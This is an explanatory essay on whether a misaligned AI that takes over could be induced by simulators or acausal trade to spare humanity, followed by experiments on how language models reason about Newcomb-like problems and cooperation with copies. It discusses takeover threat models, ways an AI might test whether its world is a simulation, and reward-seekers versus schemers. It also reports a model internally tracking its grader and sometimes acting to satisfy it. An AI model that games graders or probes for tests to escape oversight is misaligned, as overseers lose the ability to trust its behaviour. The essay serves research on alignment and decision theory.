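Once the AI has rewritten itself so that it can no longer harm the humans, it may conquer the rest of its universe. As it expands, it will grow more confident that its world is real, since simulators would be unlikely to create such a large one, but it will still be unable to harm the humans. An AI that understood its own code might be able to bind its later self in this way, though people cannot. Matolcsi notes that the AI would first have to solve its own version of the alignment problem.

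He would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two if it left some humans alive and free. An AI that destroyed everyone's bodies but kept running copies of their minds would also get two. He would add up to ten more for improvements to Earth that he approved of and that its inhabitants did not really object to.

Soares objects that people would have to spell out what they wanted in the AI's own terms. Matolcsi replies that the AI can work out what they want. During training, it had to predict which of its actions people would reward, and predicting what the simulators will reward is a harder problem of the same kind. This reply is convincing for a request as simple as leaving people alone, but weaker for the improvements, where the AI would have to guess what people would approve of after much more reflection.

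### When would an AI accept?

Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, so it values ten planets ten times as much as one. Let c be the probability it gives to being in a simulation of this kind. If its world is real, it loses one planet by sparing Earth. If its world is simulated, it gains ten real planets by sparing Earth and loses nothing that matters outside the simulation. It does better by sparing Earth when 10c > 1 − c, or when c is above 1/11 (about 9.1%).

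The right value of c depends on how often civilisations succeed at alignment and how many simulations each successful one runs. In an example from the comments on Matolcsi's post, half of all civilisations succeed, and each of these runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a young AI that knows only this should assign a probability of two thirds to being in a simulation.

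More generally, let p be the share of worlds where alignment succeeds, and let each successful civilisation run N simulations. Simulated and real takeovers then occur in the ratio p × N to 1 − p. The AI should spare Earth when 10 × p × N is greater than 1 − p. Since 10 × N is the total payment that each successful civilisation makes, the condition is:

- total payment > (1 − p)/p planets

If p is 0.2, the total has to be more than four planets, so a single simulation with a prize of ten would do.

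The same condition follows from treating the arrangement as an acausal trade. AIs that take over give up one planet in a share 1 − p of worlds and receive the payment in the remaining share p. An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips across these worlds has no reason to care how many simulations anyone runs. A civilisation could run a million simulations and pay ten planets in each, or predict the AI's conduct in some other way and pay ten million planets once, and the AI would value both equally.

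For this reason, Soares said that the argument did not need the simulations and that nobody would be tricking anyone. Matolcsi largely agreed about an AI that followed an updateless policy, but he did not think anyone could be confident that the first AI to take over would reason that way. It might follow causal decision theory and consider only how likely it was to be in a simulation at that moment. He would therefore spread the payment over many simulations, since running them would take few resources compared with the planets.

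Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saw a drawback in relying on such an AI. If the number of simulations alone could sway it, anyone able to run them could exploit it, so humanity's descendants would compete with many others to influence it, and it might lose everything it had.

Matolcsi offers different terms to an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task. The simulators guarantee its survival if it builds an aligned successor that will protect it and hands over power to that successor. If it only spares humanity, they give it a 50% chance of survival, and if it does neither, at most 25%. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a simulation, and would certainly survive in the real world if it kept power. It should then hand over power if the chance that its real-world successor would fail to protect it is below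 about 5.6%. A commenter objected that other simulators would compete for the favours of any AI that reasoned like this, and Matolcsi came to think this part of his plan would probably fail.

### How small might the chance of success be?

Soares's main doubt was about p. He discussed it in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe constantly splits into branches where chance events turn out differently. A person who gives humanity a 20% chance because she doesn't know whether alignment is easy or hard can't conclude that humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from now. If alignment is too hard for us, we may fail in nearly all of them, and an AI that has taken over is better placed than she is to know this.

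Soares supposed that humanity's success required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds. Then p is 2^-75, and the payment for one planet comes to about 4 × 10^22 planets. He concluded that the successful branches would struggle to buy even a single star for the others, even if they offered everything they had.

The Sun has the mass of about 333,000 Earths, so 4 × 10^22 planets contain roughly as much matter as 10^17 stars. That is about a ten-millionth of the reachable universe, based on Soares's own figure for a star system's share. If the AI gave up nothing except Earth's matter, the successful branches would have enough to repay it even at these odds. The objection is more serious if sparing Earth also delays the AI's expansion.

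Matolcsi also asked why anyone should count only the branches that start from the present. He would include branches that split off two hundred years ago, or any civilisation similar enough to ours that his making the proposal is evidence that someone there would carry it out. He expected many such civilisations to be unsure about alignment before they succeeded, and so to have the same motive for hedging. Soares answered that people in branches that split off last year would care about us almost as much as they care about themselves, but if we fail, nearly all of them fail too. Branches that split off centuries ago contain more survivors, but in his view those survivors have far more failed civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

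Matolcsi and Greenblatt then argued that a figure as low as 2^-75 for the present day did not fit with Soares's choice of career. Small chance events determine which children are born, so a single quantum coincidence some decades ago could have replaced Soares with someone else. If his work reduces the risk of takeover by even one part in ten billion, a few coincidences can change humanity's prospects by far more than 2^-75. If his work matters less than that, Matolcsi said, he would do more good by buying malaria bednets.

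Soares replied that he had meant the figure as the threshold at which a whole universe buys one star, not as an estimate of today's odds. He had been thinking of people who could already hear the AI's factories approaching. He thought 75 coincidences starting fifty years ago would very likely be enough to save humanity. He guessed that if Earth is doomed as things stand, saving it from now on would take more than 75, but he had not thought about this in detail. Neither side produced an estimate of p that the other accepted.

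### Would the payment reach the right AI?

Even if p is fairly large, the successful civilisation doesn't know what the AI in some other world wants. It may want paperclips, giant gold obelisks or something nobody has imagined. A commenter supposed that describing a misaligned AI's goal takes 100 bits of information. That would allow 2^100 possible goals, or about 10^30, which is more than any civilisation could satisfy.

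Matolcsi answered that each civilisation could pay AIs with just one goal, drawn at random by a quantum process so that different branches draw different goals. If alignment succeeds in a share p of worlds and K goals are equally likely, an AI with any one of them appears in a share (1 − p)/K of worlds and receives payment in a share p/K. K cancels out, so the condition on the total payment stays the same. This reply assumes that civilisations draw goals with about the same frequencies as alignment failures produce them. If only one payment in a thousand went to a kind of AI that really arises, the total would have to be a thousand times larger.

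Soares supported that point with an analogy to a gas that somebody compressed into the corner of a box long ago and that has since spread out. Inventing a plausible arrangement of the molecules today is easy, but inventing one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards is very hard. Similarly, he argued, simulators could easily invent plausible AIs but would rarely hit on one that physics had actually produced. A real AI would therefore be almost certain that it was real.

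Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as ignorant as the simulators. It sees a planet with a certain gravity and a dominant species with two eyes, but it doesn't know whether physics tends to produce such a planet. These facts are therefore equally surprising whether the world is real or simulated, so they give the AI no reason to revise its estimate of whether it is in a simulation. He imagined two AIs, one in a simulation and one in the real world, whose goals and surroundings have nothing in common. He expected both to give up a planet if they know the terms of the deal and neither can tell which one it is.

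Neither man could persuade the other in public, so they agreed to bet $100 and let three judges decide. While they were working out the terms in private, Soares conceded, calling his earlier argument straightforwardly incorrect. He now accepted that the simulators did not need to invent anything, because they could wait until a real species in their region was about to release a misaligned AI and use that as their sample. Another commenter still held that an ideal reasoner would expect most simulations to look noticeably different from reality, and would therefore take a normal-looking world to be real. Soares agreed that this might make a superintelligence hard to fool.

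Soares also pointed out that simulators who wait for a real species to fail do not need to hide. They could openly offer the victorious AI one star in exchange for the species that made it, then give that species a second star to live on. He expected such deals with nearby aliens to matter more than simulations, and he granted that some aliens might buy us because they had in effect agreed to do so.

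### Counter-simulations and tests of reality

Another commenter objected that an AI can run simulations too. After a real takeover, the AI could create a huge number of short, low-compute simulations of its own early existence, in which nobody rewards it for sparing anyone. An AI at that early stage would then conclude that it was probably in one of these simulations and that it might as well pursue its goals.

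This would not work on an AI that wants paperclips, because nothing it does in a counter-simulation affects the number of paperclips outside. By sparing Earth, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation run by humanity's descendants and loses one if it is in the real world. In the earlier example, the probabilities of these two cases were two thirds and one third. If counter-simulations raise its probability of being in one to 97%, the other two probabilities fall to 2% and 1%, but the expected gain from sparing Earth is still twenty times the expected loss.

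To change the result, the victorious AI would have to reward the copies that seized Earth. A paperclip maximiser gains nothing from this, since the planets it gave them would become paperclips anyway. The commenter had reached a similar view and doubted that the contest of simulations would take place. The commenter thought a good decision theory would have the AI consider only its chance of winning and how much each side could offer.

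If an AI instead wants its own survival, it could take over the universe, simulate its own youth many times and let every copy live forever. Matolcsi said he didn't know how to reason about this strategy, but he still expected such an AI to leave people alive on Earth, because doing so would use very little of its resources and might help it survive if humans were simulating it.

Other simulators might also want something from the AI. Soares asked why they would reward kindness to humans rather than, say, skill at pursuing one's own goals. One commenter added that in some worlds the descendants of crows or crocodiles might have built aligned AIs, and might control more of reality than humanity's descendants do. Matolcsi answered that people have an unusual reason to care about this episode in history. Some of the simulators might have lived through the arrival of advanced AI and might remember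 fearing for their families, while ancient crows never hoped that their descendants would protect other crows from primates. He couldn't rule out that an AI would be too unsure about its simulators to do what any of them wanted.

All this assumes that the AI cannot tell a simulation from the real world. Soares thought it could, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation within it. An AI might test its world by factoring certain large numbers, or by trading on a stock market and checking whether the market responds as one full of real people would. Matolcsi accepts that simulations built with present technology would fail such tests. He relies on much richer simulators, who could also interfere with the AI's senses and even its thoughts, and on the rule that an AI forfeits its reward as soon as it starts testing.

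Matolcsi would make it a rule that every being in the simulations ends up glad that it existed, so nobody would simulate an AI doomed to constant misery. An AI that was always miserable could therefore infer that its world was real and that it was free to kill everyone. Matolcsi accepts this gap because he cares more about the rule than about deterring such an AI. He would prefer the humans in the simulations to be played by actors from outside or to lack consciousness. If neither was possible, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make up for what they had suffered.

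### What does sparing Earth cost?

An AI that leaves people alive gives up one planet, but it may also lose time. The fastest way to start settling the universe might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, which would make it uninhabitable. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies move permanently out of reach each year. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Expanding alien civilisations could increase that loss. Matolcsi reasons that they must be at least 100 million light years away, and he takes the loss from a year's delay to be at most one part in 100 million.

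The payment that satisfies the AI depends heavily on which of these costs it faces:

| Share of worlds where alignment succeeds | Payment if sparing Earth costs one planet | Payment if it costs one part in 100 million of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 planet | 1 part in 100 million |
| 1 in 5 | 4 planets | 4 parts in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 planets | about 1 part in 100,000 |
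| 1 in a billion | about a billion planets | about 10 universes |
| 2^-75 | about 4 × 10^22 planets | about 4 × 10^14 universes |

Matolcsi expected that people who cared about their friends and families would readily give one ten-millionth of humanity's future resources. With that budget, a successful civilisation can make up for a year's delay only if p is above 1/11. If it spent all its resources, p could be as low as about one in 100 million. So the proposal can work even if success is unlikely, but if the delay matters to the AI, it fails well before the probability of success falls to 2^-75.

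The delay may be shorter than a year, or the AI may not mind it. A careful AI might spend a long time making sure it could control its probes before launching any, and it could build its first factories on Mars. One commenter replied that the bigger problem with leaving people alive was that they might build a second AI and threaten the first one's victory. The commenter thought an AI was more likely to scan people's brains quickly and revive them some years later. Matolcsi agreed that the takeover might be very violent, but didn't see why it would require hunting down everyone in Argentina.

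His proposal offers little protection during the takeover. An AI racing against rivals has the whole universe to gain, and losing a few planets would not stop it from using weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances. A commenter noted that the AI may also not yet be good at predicting distant civilisations at this stage. If its early decisions don't depend on what those civilisations would pay, they have no reason to reward those decisions.

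### Would the survivors pay?

The AI must also expect the successful civilisation to pay, even though that civilisation will have long since stopped fearing for its life. If there is only a 50% chance that it will pay, the payment has to double, so at p = 0.2 the AI needs a promise of more than eight planets. A commenter urged Matolcsi to promise only to think carefully about the plan later, because acausal trade might have dangers that nobody yet understands. Matolcsi worried that his future self would decide to keep the planets, since he would have nothing to lose by doing so. In the end he stood by his promise to help pay, unless a serious objection emerges that nobody knows about yet.

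People who value every planet equally would lose from the deal. With p at 0.2 and a payment of ten planets, humanity gives up an average of two planets in the worlds where alignment succeeds and keeps an average of 0.8 in the worlds where it fails. The same kind of loss follows from any offer a paperclip maximiser would accept, since the AI must receive more than it gives up. The deal makes sense to people who care more about the present inhabitants of Earth than about what they could do with a few distant planets.

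Soares doubted that a wise civilisation would make such a trade, because he thought one large universe would be worth more than two half its size. Matolcsi answered that a small minority could pay out of its own share. He added that anyone who refuses to give up a billionth of the future for this purpose should stop appealing to the public's fear that AI will kill their children. Another participant said utilitarians in the distant future might not regard a tiny fraction as trivial because, unlike people today, they would have a use for every planet.

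Some commenters suggested that the civilisation could recreate the dead people in its own universe without paying an AI to spare them. This is an adequate substitute only if a copy of someone's daughter, living elsewhere, is as good as the daughter surviving. Matolcsi wants the people on this Earth to live. He conceded that his preferences here may not be coherent, and that such arguments had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare.

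### Insurance before anyone knows the odds

Greenblatt defended a different reason to pay. He imagined three planets with intelligent life, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. The inhabitants would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. If they agree that any planet that keeps control will pay the AIs that take over the others to spare the inhabitants, everyone survives unless all three planets lose control. Each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%.

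Once a civilisation has kept control of its AI, it gains nothing by paying. Greenblatt argued that it should pay anyway, as an updateless agent does in counterfactual mugging. Each civilisation only has to follow the policy that all of them would have chosen when they knew equally little about their own prospects, so they never have to meet. By the end of the discussion, Matolcsi said that he would emphasise this idea more if he rewrote his post, but that most readers would still do better to think in terms of simulations.

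Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat who now wants to join an insurance pool. Healthy people might give him money out of kindness, but they would not insure him. He argued that a civilisation that thought a little harder could work out that it was more competent than we are, and would not want to share our risks. It could also spend its insurance budget better. For example, if it feared that some of its own citizens might release an AI too early, it could find out exactly what that AI would want and offer to pay for it. Soares thought we should be suspicious of an agreement that would be void if anyone examined it too closely.

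Greenblatt replied that the pool could consist entirely of civilisations that looked about as capable as ours does today. He thought more than one in a thousand of them would keep control, even in the worst tenth of the cases where an AI takes over Earth. If exactly one in a thousand did, each survivor would have 999 others to rescue. This would use about one part in 100,000 of its resources if each rescue meant a year's delay. Members willing to give a thousandth of their resources could cover this a hundred times over.

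It therefore matters how correlated the failures are. Soares thought that a much wiser civilisation might find alignment manageable, while Earth and every civilisation at its level would come nowhere near solving it. In that case, nearly all the members of Greenblatt's pool would fail for the same reason. Soares also expected other parties to make the AIs competing offers, and he doubted that alien rescuers would know how to give humans a life they wanted. The rescuers might grant each person freedom and a supply of wishes in a way that many people did not survive.

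A participant who joined the discussion later thought Soares had the wrong decision-maker in mind. Present-day humans cannot make their choices depend on what distant aliens do, so an aligned AI would have to carry out the agreement for them. Such an AI could disregard how competent its makers had been, much as an agent in counterfactual mugging disregards the result of the coin toss. This would keep the pool together only if most of its members ended up with updateless AIs, and the participant was not sure how many would.

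### How likely are people to survive a takeover?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt concludes that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He also leaves aside the possibility that we are in a simulation, which he calls a huge complication. Matolcsi had accepted that the reasoning that should persuade an AI it is in a simulation should also persuade us, but he tentatively concluded that this shouldn't affect what people do.

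In the 2024 discussion of Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt's first guess was that evolved species and their descendants control about half of all resources. He thought that avoiding the worst slaughter would still be fairly cheap if the true share were one in a thousand. He agreed with Soares that payment for human survival was more likely to come from kindness than from insurance. If kindness had not already achieved most of what was possible, his wild guess was that insurance had a 35% chance of making a difference, or 20% on Soares's more pessimistic view of humanity's prospects.

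The participant who had brought up the aligned AI's role gave a 30% chance that some form of insurance would save a substantial part of humanity after a takeover, provided that nothing requiring fewer resources had already done so. The same participant separately gave a 15% chance of survival through evidential cooperation with distant agents. These figures rest on judgements about agents that nobody has observed, so they show little beyond how seriously the participants took the idea.

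Other estimates of the danger do not depend mainly on trade. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%. Matolcsi quotes a similar estimate with approval. He presents his own argument as a strong case against putting the probability that literally everyone dies above 80%, but adds that an AI might not take simulations seriously enough for any of this to matter.

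After his concession, Soares still told people to expect "oblivion". He accepted that aliens might buy copies of human minds from the AI that had killed us, and that some might treat the copies well. But others would buy them for alien reasons, so he thought the results were more likely to be strange than pleasant. He saw no need to mention this whenever he warned people about AI, just as someone who recommends seat belts need not discuss whether people are really immortal.

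If the AI kept Matolcsi's bargain, people would have Earth and the AI would have the rest of the reachable universe. One commenter thought that counting the deaths from a takeover missed most of the harm, because losing humanity's whole future would be vastly worse than losing a few billion lives. Matolcsi does not claim that payment could recover that future, and he still wants people to prevent a takeover by ordinary means.

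## Do present AI systems respond to incentives from agents they cannot reach?

Researchers can study existing language models to try to learn whether the models have preferences that a distant agent could satisfy, and how they reason about agents who predict or resemble them. Researchers cannot yet test whether a superintelligence would spare Earth in exchange for ten planets.

### Rewards from someone other than the trainer

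Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might do its tasks well because it has come to care about them, or it might become a reward-seeker, which does them well because it wants the score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seekers in a wider class of AIs that want influence over how the deployed system will behave, or want something that leads fairly directly to that influence. A schemer wants the same influence, but as a means to a further goal.

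A model that seeks reward may be influenced by people other than whoever controls its score, because they can promise it rewards too. Suppose a stranger announces that she will run copies of a model in 2040 and give them full marks if the model admitted its mistakes in 2026, while its present grader takes off a point for each admission. The model then has to weigh the distant reward against the points it would lose now.

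If records survive until 2040, the stranger's promise is an ordinary causal incentive. Whether it gives the model a reason to comply depends more on which rewards the model wants. If it wants only a high score on its current task, she can offer it nothing. If it wants high scores for all its copies at any time, she competes with the trainers to influence it, and so does anyone else who might one day run the model. It would then have to judge whether she would keep her promise and whether a rival would reward the opposite behaviour. It would have a more direct reason to comply if it thought it might be in one of her simulations, as in anthropic capture.

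Promising a larger reward may not help the stranger much, because a model that values marks on a fixed scale can't get more than full marks. If complying loses the model one point now, and full marks in 2040 are worth ten such points to it, it will comply only if it assigns a probability above one in ten to her giving them.

The incentive would be acausal if the model gave up a point to help a copy of itself on an unrelated task, without any contact, because its choice was evidence that the copy would do the same. In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen expects that reward-seekers would not do this and would probably follow CDT. A model that cooperated across episodes (separate training tasks) would sometimes give up reward in the current one, so training would gradually remove the tendency. Mallen argues that a reward-seeker would not imitate CDT during training to keep its real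 decision theory for later, because it has no reason to preserve that theory beyond the current episode. A schemer might have such a reason, and training could also produce other tendencies that happened to go with high reward.

The same argument applies to the stranger's promise only if offers like it came up in training, where a model that gave up points for one would score lower. Otherwise, a willingness to accept such an offer could survive, because training removes only tendencies that lower reward during training.

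Oesterheld (2019) studied how a simplified agent would behave in Newcomb-like problems if it tried to maximise the score an overseer gives it after each action. The agent's behaviour depends on the overseer's views as well as its own. For example, an overseer who always gave high marks for taking both boxes would tend to produce an agent that takes both.

### What models know and which answers they prefer

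In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset, now known as DTBench, for testing how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers, such as what causal decision theory would recommend. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model itself would take one box. Random guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right. Oesterheld and colleagues believe a perfect reasoner would score at or close to 100%, because a second expert checked every answer.

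In the 2024 tests, models with higher capability scores tended to prefer EDT's answers to CDT's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Capability and agreement with EDT both increased when the models used more computation to answer.

This does not show that the models follow EDT, because the dataset scores agreement only with EDT and CDT, and FDT usually gives the same answer as EDT on its questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend, and the model chose what it took to be FDT's answer in 100 of them. In 90 transcripts it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose their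 shared answer ten times. Experts have not labelled the questions with FDT's recommendations, so some of the model's judgements about FDT may be wrong.

In one of these transcripts, Mythos 5 was given the blackmail letter about a possible scandal, which would persuade an EDT agent to pay. It refused, arguing that paying would only be "managing the news". But it also recognised the case from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they recommend refusing, and noted that the expected answer was no. It may have refused because of the argument or because it thought that was the answer the test was looking for.

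FDT explains less about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. Emery Cooper reviewed the questions on which it did not fully agree with EDT and set aside some unsuitable ones, including some about whether an argument for a theory is any good. A model could reject a bad argument for EDT and still prefer EDT. On 13 of the 17 remaining questions, Cooper thought that EDT and FDT gave the same answer, so a preference for FDT could not explain the disagreement. In one, a disguised version of the smoking lesion, the model chose the equivalent of not smoking, although in Cooper's view FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend smoking.

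A more informal test from early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, gave seven models Newcomb's problem, and all of them took one box. When the large prize was only $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. DeepSeek and Grok each calculated that one box was now worth about $990 and both boxes about $1,010, but Grok still took one. The post describes Grok's choice as more principled, but neither EDT nor FDT supports it on Grok's own figures, because with a $1,001 prize, taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok may have learned that one-boxing is the right answer without connecting it to the reasons for it. The post acknowledges that the wording of its questions may have influenced the models and that a rigorous test would repeat each question thousands of times.

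### Games against similar players

A post from June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, mentioned pilot results in which models were less inclined to cooperate with a twin than to take one box, although the two problems have a similar structure. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested such cooperation more systematically. They told nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, then had them play a single prisoner's dilemma, sampling each decision ten times. When they said nothing about similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time.

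| Model | Behaviour as the reported similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%; always cooperate from some point between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80% similarity, in 70% of games, then falls back to never cooperating |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every level, including 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every level and cooperates slightly more as similarity rises |

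Another model read the players' written reasoning and classified the reasons they gave. The players almost always mentioned their own payoff and seldom mentioned everyone's welfare. As similarity rose, they appealed more often to Hofstadter's idea of superrationality. If this reasoning reflects how they decided, most of the cooperation was self-interested.

Kundu and colleagues define a new kind of equilibrium. Suppose all players follow the same strategy and one of them considers switching to a different one. She assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is an equilibrium if no switch would benefit her. When b is 0, this is the Nash equilibrium of ordinary game theory, in which each player treats the others' choices as fixed. When b is 1, she is in effect choosing for everyone, so only the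 best shared strategy is an equilibrium.

With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting can expect:

- 1 × b + 5 × (1 − b) = 5 − 4b

She gets 3 by continuing to cooperate, so she gains nothing by switching once b is at least 1/2. The earlier threshold for near copies was higher (5/7) because that calculation assumed a partner who failed to match her would do the opposite. In the prisoner's dilemma that Kundu and colleagues used, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 1/2. A CDT agent would reject the calculation.

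Most of the models relied on the score without considering whether it was evidence about the other player. In some games, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score was based on answers to a particular test, such as a set of moral dilemmas or a questionnaire about everyday interests. The choice of test made little difference. When the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised it as noise, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of games, respectively, when it was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

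A model that behaves like this does not meet the sensitivity condition. It would cooperate with a defector that somebody had labelled as similar, so the other player would gain nothing by cooperating. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use false scores to manipulate AI agents.

Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores for five of the models and had them play one another. Scores based on personality or moral questions were high, and the models achieved about 72% of the benefit of full cooperation. On a difficult exam, the models gave very different answers, so their scores were low and they defected almost every time. When the models instead judged their own similarity after reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave high ratings even for the exam. Kundu and colleagues mention a related experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended on whether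 a model expected the other player to share its reasoning rather than on whether they were the same model.

### Training a model against its own copies

If Mallen's argument is right, training should weaken a model's willingness to cooperate with its copies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested something close to this. In one of its 32 scenarios, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. Two instances of Kimi K2.6 play the stallholders, and both read the same instructions. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets nothing. If only one slashes, that stallholder gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

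At each step, the training algorithm collected 16 attempts at a scenario and graded each by its average score against the other 15. It reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose eight attempts hold and eight slash. The average scores are:

- hold: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 ≈ −0.07
- slash: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07

The group's average is 0.5, so training makes slashing more likely. If all 16 copies hold, each gets 1, and if all 16 slash, each gets 0. In both cases every score equals the average, so the algorithm reinforces neither choice, even though the copies do better when they all hold. Training therefore produces a model that does better against any fixed opponent but worse against itself.

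After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, it switched 24 answers from EDT's choice to CDT's and two the other way. The net change of 22 was about 32% of the questions on which it had originally agreed only with EDT. Only three of the 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas between copies, so the effect had spread beyond the games Kimi was trained on. Kimi still answered almost 90% of the capability questions correctly.

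The result supports Mallen's view that this kind of training favours CDT, but it does not show that Kimi became a reward-seeker. The experimenters chose a simplified set-up that made the effect easy to observe, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games so close to the twin dilemma. In more realistic settings the pressure towards CDT may be weaker, although there may be much more training overall. Other training could also override that pressure.

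Developers can avoid the effect by rewarding the copies for their combined score, since two cooperators then do better than any other pair. One commenter thought AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to make their models coordinate. Another replied that these reasons would produce only the kind of agent a CDT agent would turn itself into, which would work well with its copies but have no reason to cooperate with distant strangers. The first commenter answered that training copies to cooperate would probably push a model towards EDT or FDT, because those are the main theories it already knows that recommend cooperating. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

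### From answers to behaviour

Kimi's answers also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, none of its answers called cooperating with a twin irrational, but 18 out of 20 did afterwards. When the question was whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, every answer was no, before and after training. Kimi's written reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it to reconsider and agree that cooperation was rational.

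Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol seem more settled, since each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked for the correct theory. A commenter on the Kimi experiment doubted that such answers reveal a real preference, because few people have heard of FDT and those who ask about it usually like it, so a model may be giving the answer its user is likely to want. The commenter predicted that asking in a different context would produce different answers.

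Models may also adapt to whoever is grading them. Anthropic examined the internal activity of a version of Mythos 5 during training on coding tasks, and found that it often represented that it would be graded without mentioning this in its text. This usually seemed to be a passive belief, but sometimes the model appeared to choose actions to satisfy the grader. The method used to translate internal activity into words can produce false details, so Anthropic checked the results with a second method. This is some evidence that a model can respond to a grader in its own training, but not that it would respond to one in 2040 or in another possible world.

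None of these experiments shows a model acting on an acausal incentive outside a puzzle or toy game, though such evidence may exist elsewhere. The payoffs were only points or imaginary money. A better test would give a model ordinary work in which helping an unseen copy meant giving up something the model was trying to get, and would not resemble a famous problem. Such a test would be difficult to arrange, since Kimi reliably recognised the dilemma even in scenarios that left out terms such as "twin" and "Newcomb".

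Even a model that acted on its answers to Newcomb's problem would respond to a distant reward only if it wanted that reward. The problem assumes that the agent wants the money, so a model can answer it without revealing whether it wants anything beyond its current task.

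## Should anyone cooperate with distant agents who reason alike?

Under evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent helps distant strangers because her choice is evidence of what similar agents choose. The idea grew out of Hofstadter's superrationality.

Hofstadter put this question to friends and colleagues in an experiment he described in 1983. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) retells it with simplified payoffs. Twenty people receive the same letter and answer without consulting each other. Cooperating adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and defecting adds $5 to the player's own. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects, but whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting.

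Hofstadter thought that rational people would all reach the same answer and so cooperate, but 14 of his 20 players defected. One, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the question but decided that he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. Those who cooperated often did so for reasons other than Hofstadter's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the person who sold it, another player had tossed a coin, and a third did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

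In the simplified game, an EDT player gives up $5 by cooperating and gains $2 for each extra cooperator. She should therefore cooperate if doing so raises the number of other cooperators she expects by more than 2.5. With 19 other players, her choice has to make each about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate, but with a million others, an increase of 2.5 in a million would be enough. Weak correlations matter little in a group of friends, so Oesterheld looks to a much larger population. He cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2003 that the simplest and most popular cosmological model was a spatially infinite universe. Such a universe would contain vast numbers of agents whom no signal from Earth could ever reach, and some of them would presumably think about this problem much as we do.

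To cooperate, these agents must also want different things and care about regions they will never see. Each must be able to work out roughly what the others want and have some power to provide it. Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members, whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, so we could do nothing for them however well they reasoned.

Finally, cooperation must leave everyone better off. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with very little of it left. She can either achieve 1 more unit of what she wants or create a happy society full of art and science, which would achieve 100 units of what distant agents want. Somewhere else, an art lover may live in a world full of art and misery, where she could reduce the misery while giving up little of what she wants. Both gain if each helps the other. But two rulers gain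 nothing from an exchange if one wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and each can make either equally well.

### When does a sacrifice pay?

Suppose an agent can give up 10 units of what she values to give a distant counterpart 30 units of what he values, and he has the same option in reverse. Let d be the amount by which her choosing the act raises the probability that he chooses it too. She gives up 10 units and gains 30 × d on average, so the act is worthwhile for an EDT agent when d is more than 1/3.

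If she thinks he is 50% likely to help if she helps and 10% likely if she doesn't, d is 0.4 and she gains 2 units. If the second figure is 30%, d is 0.2 and she loses 4.

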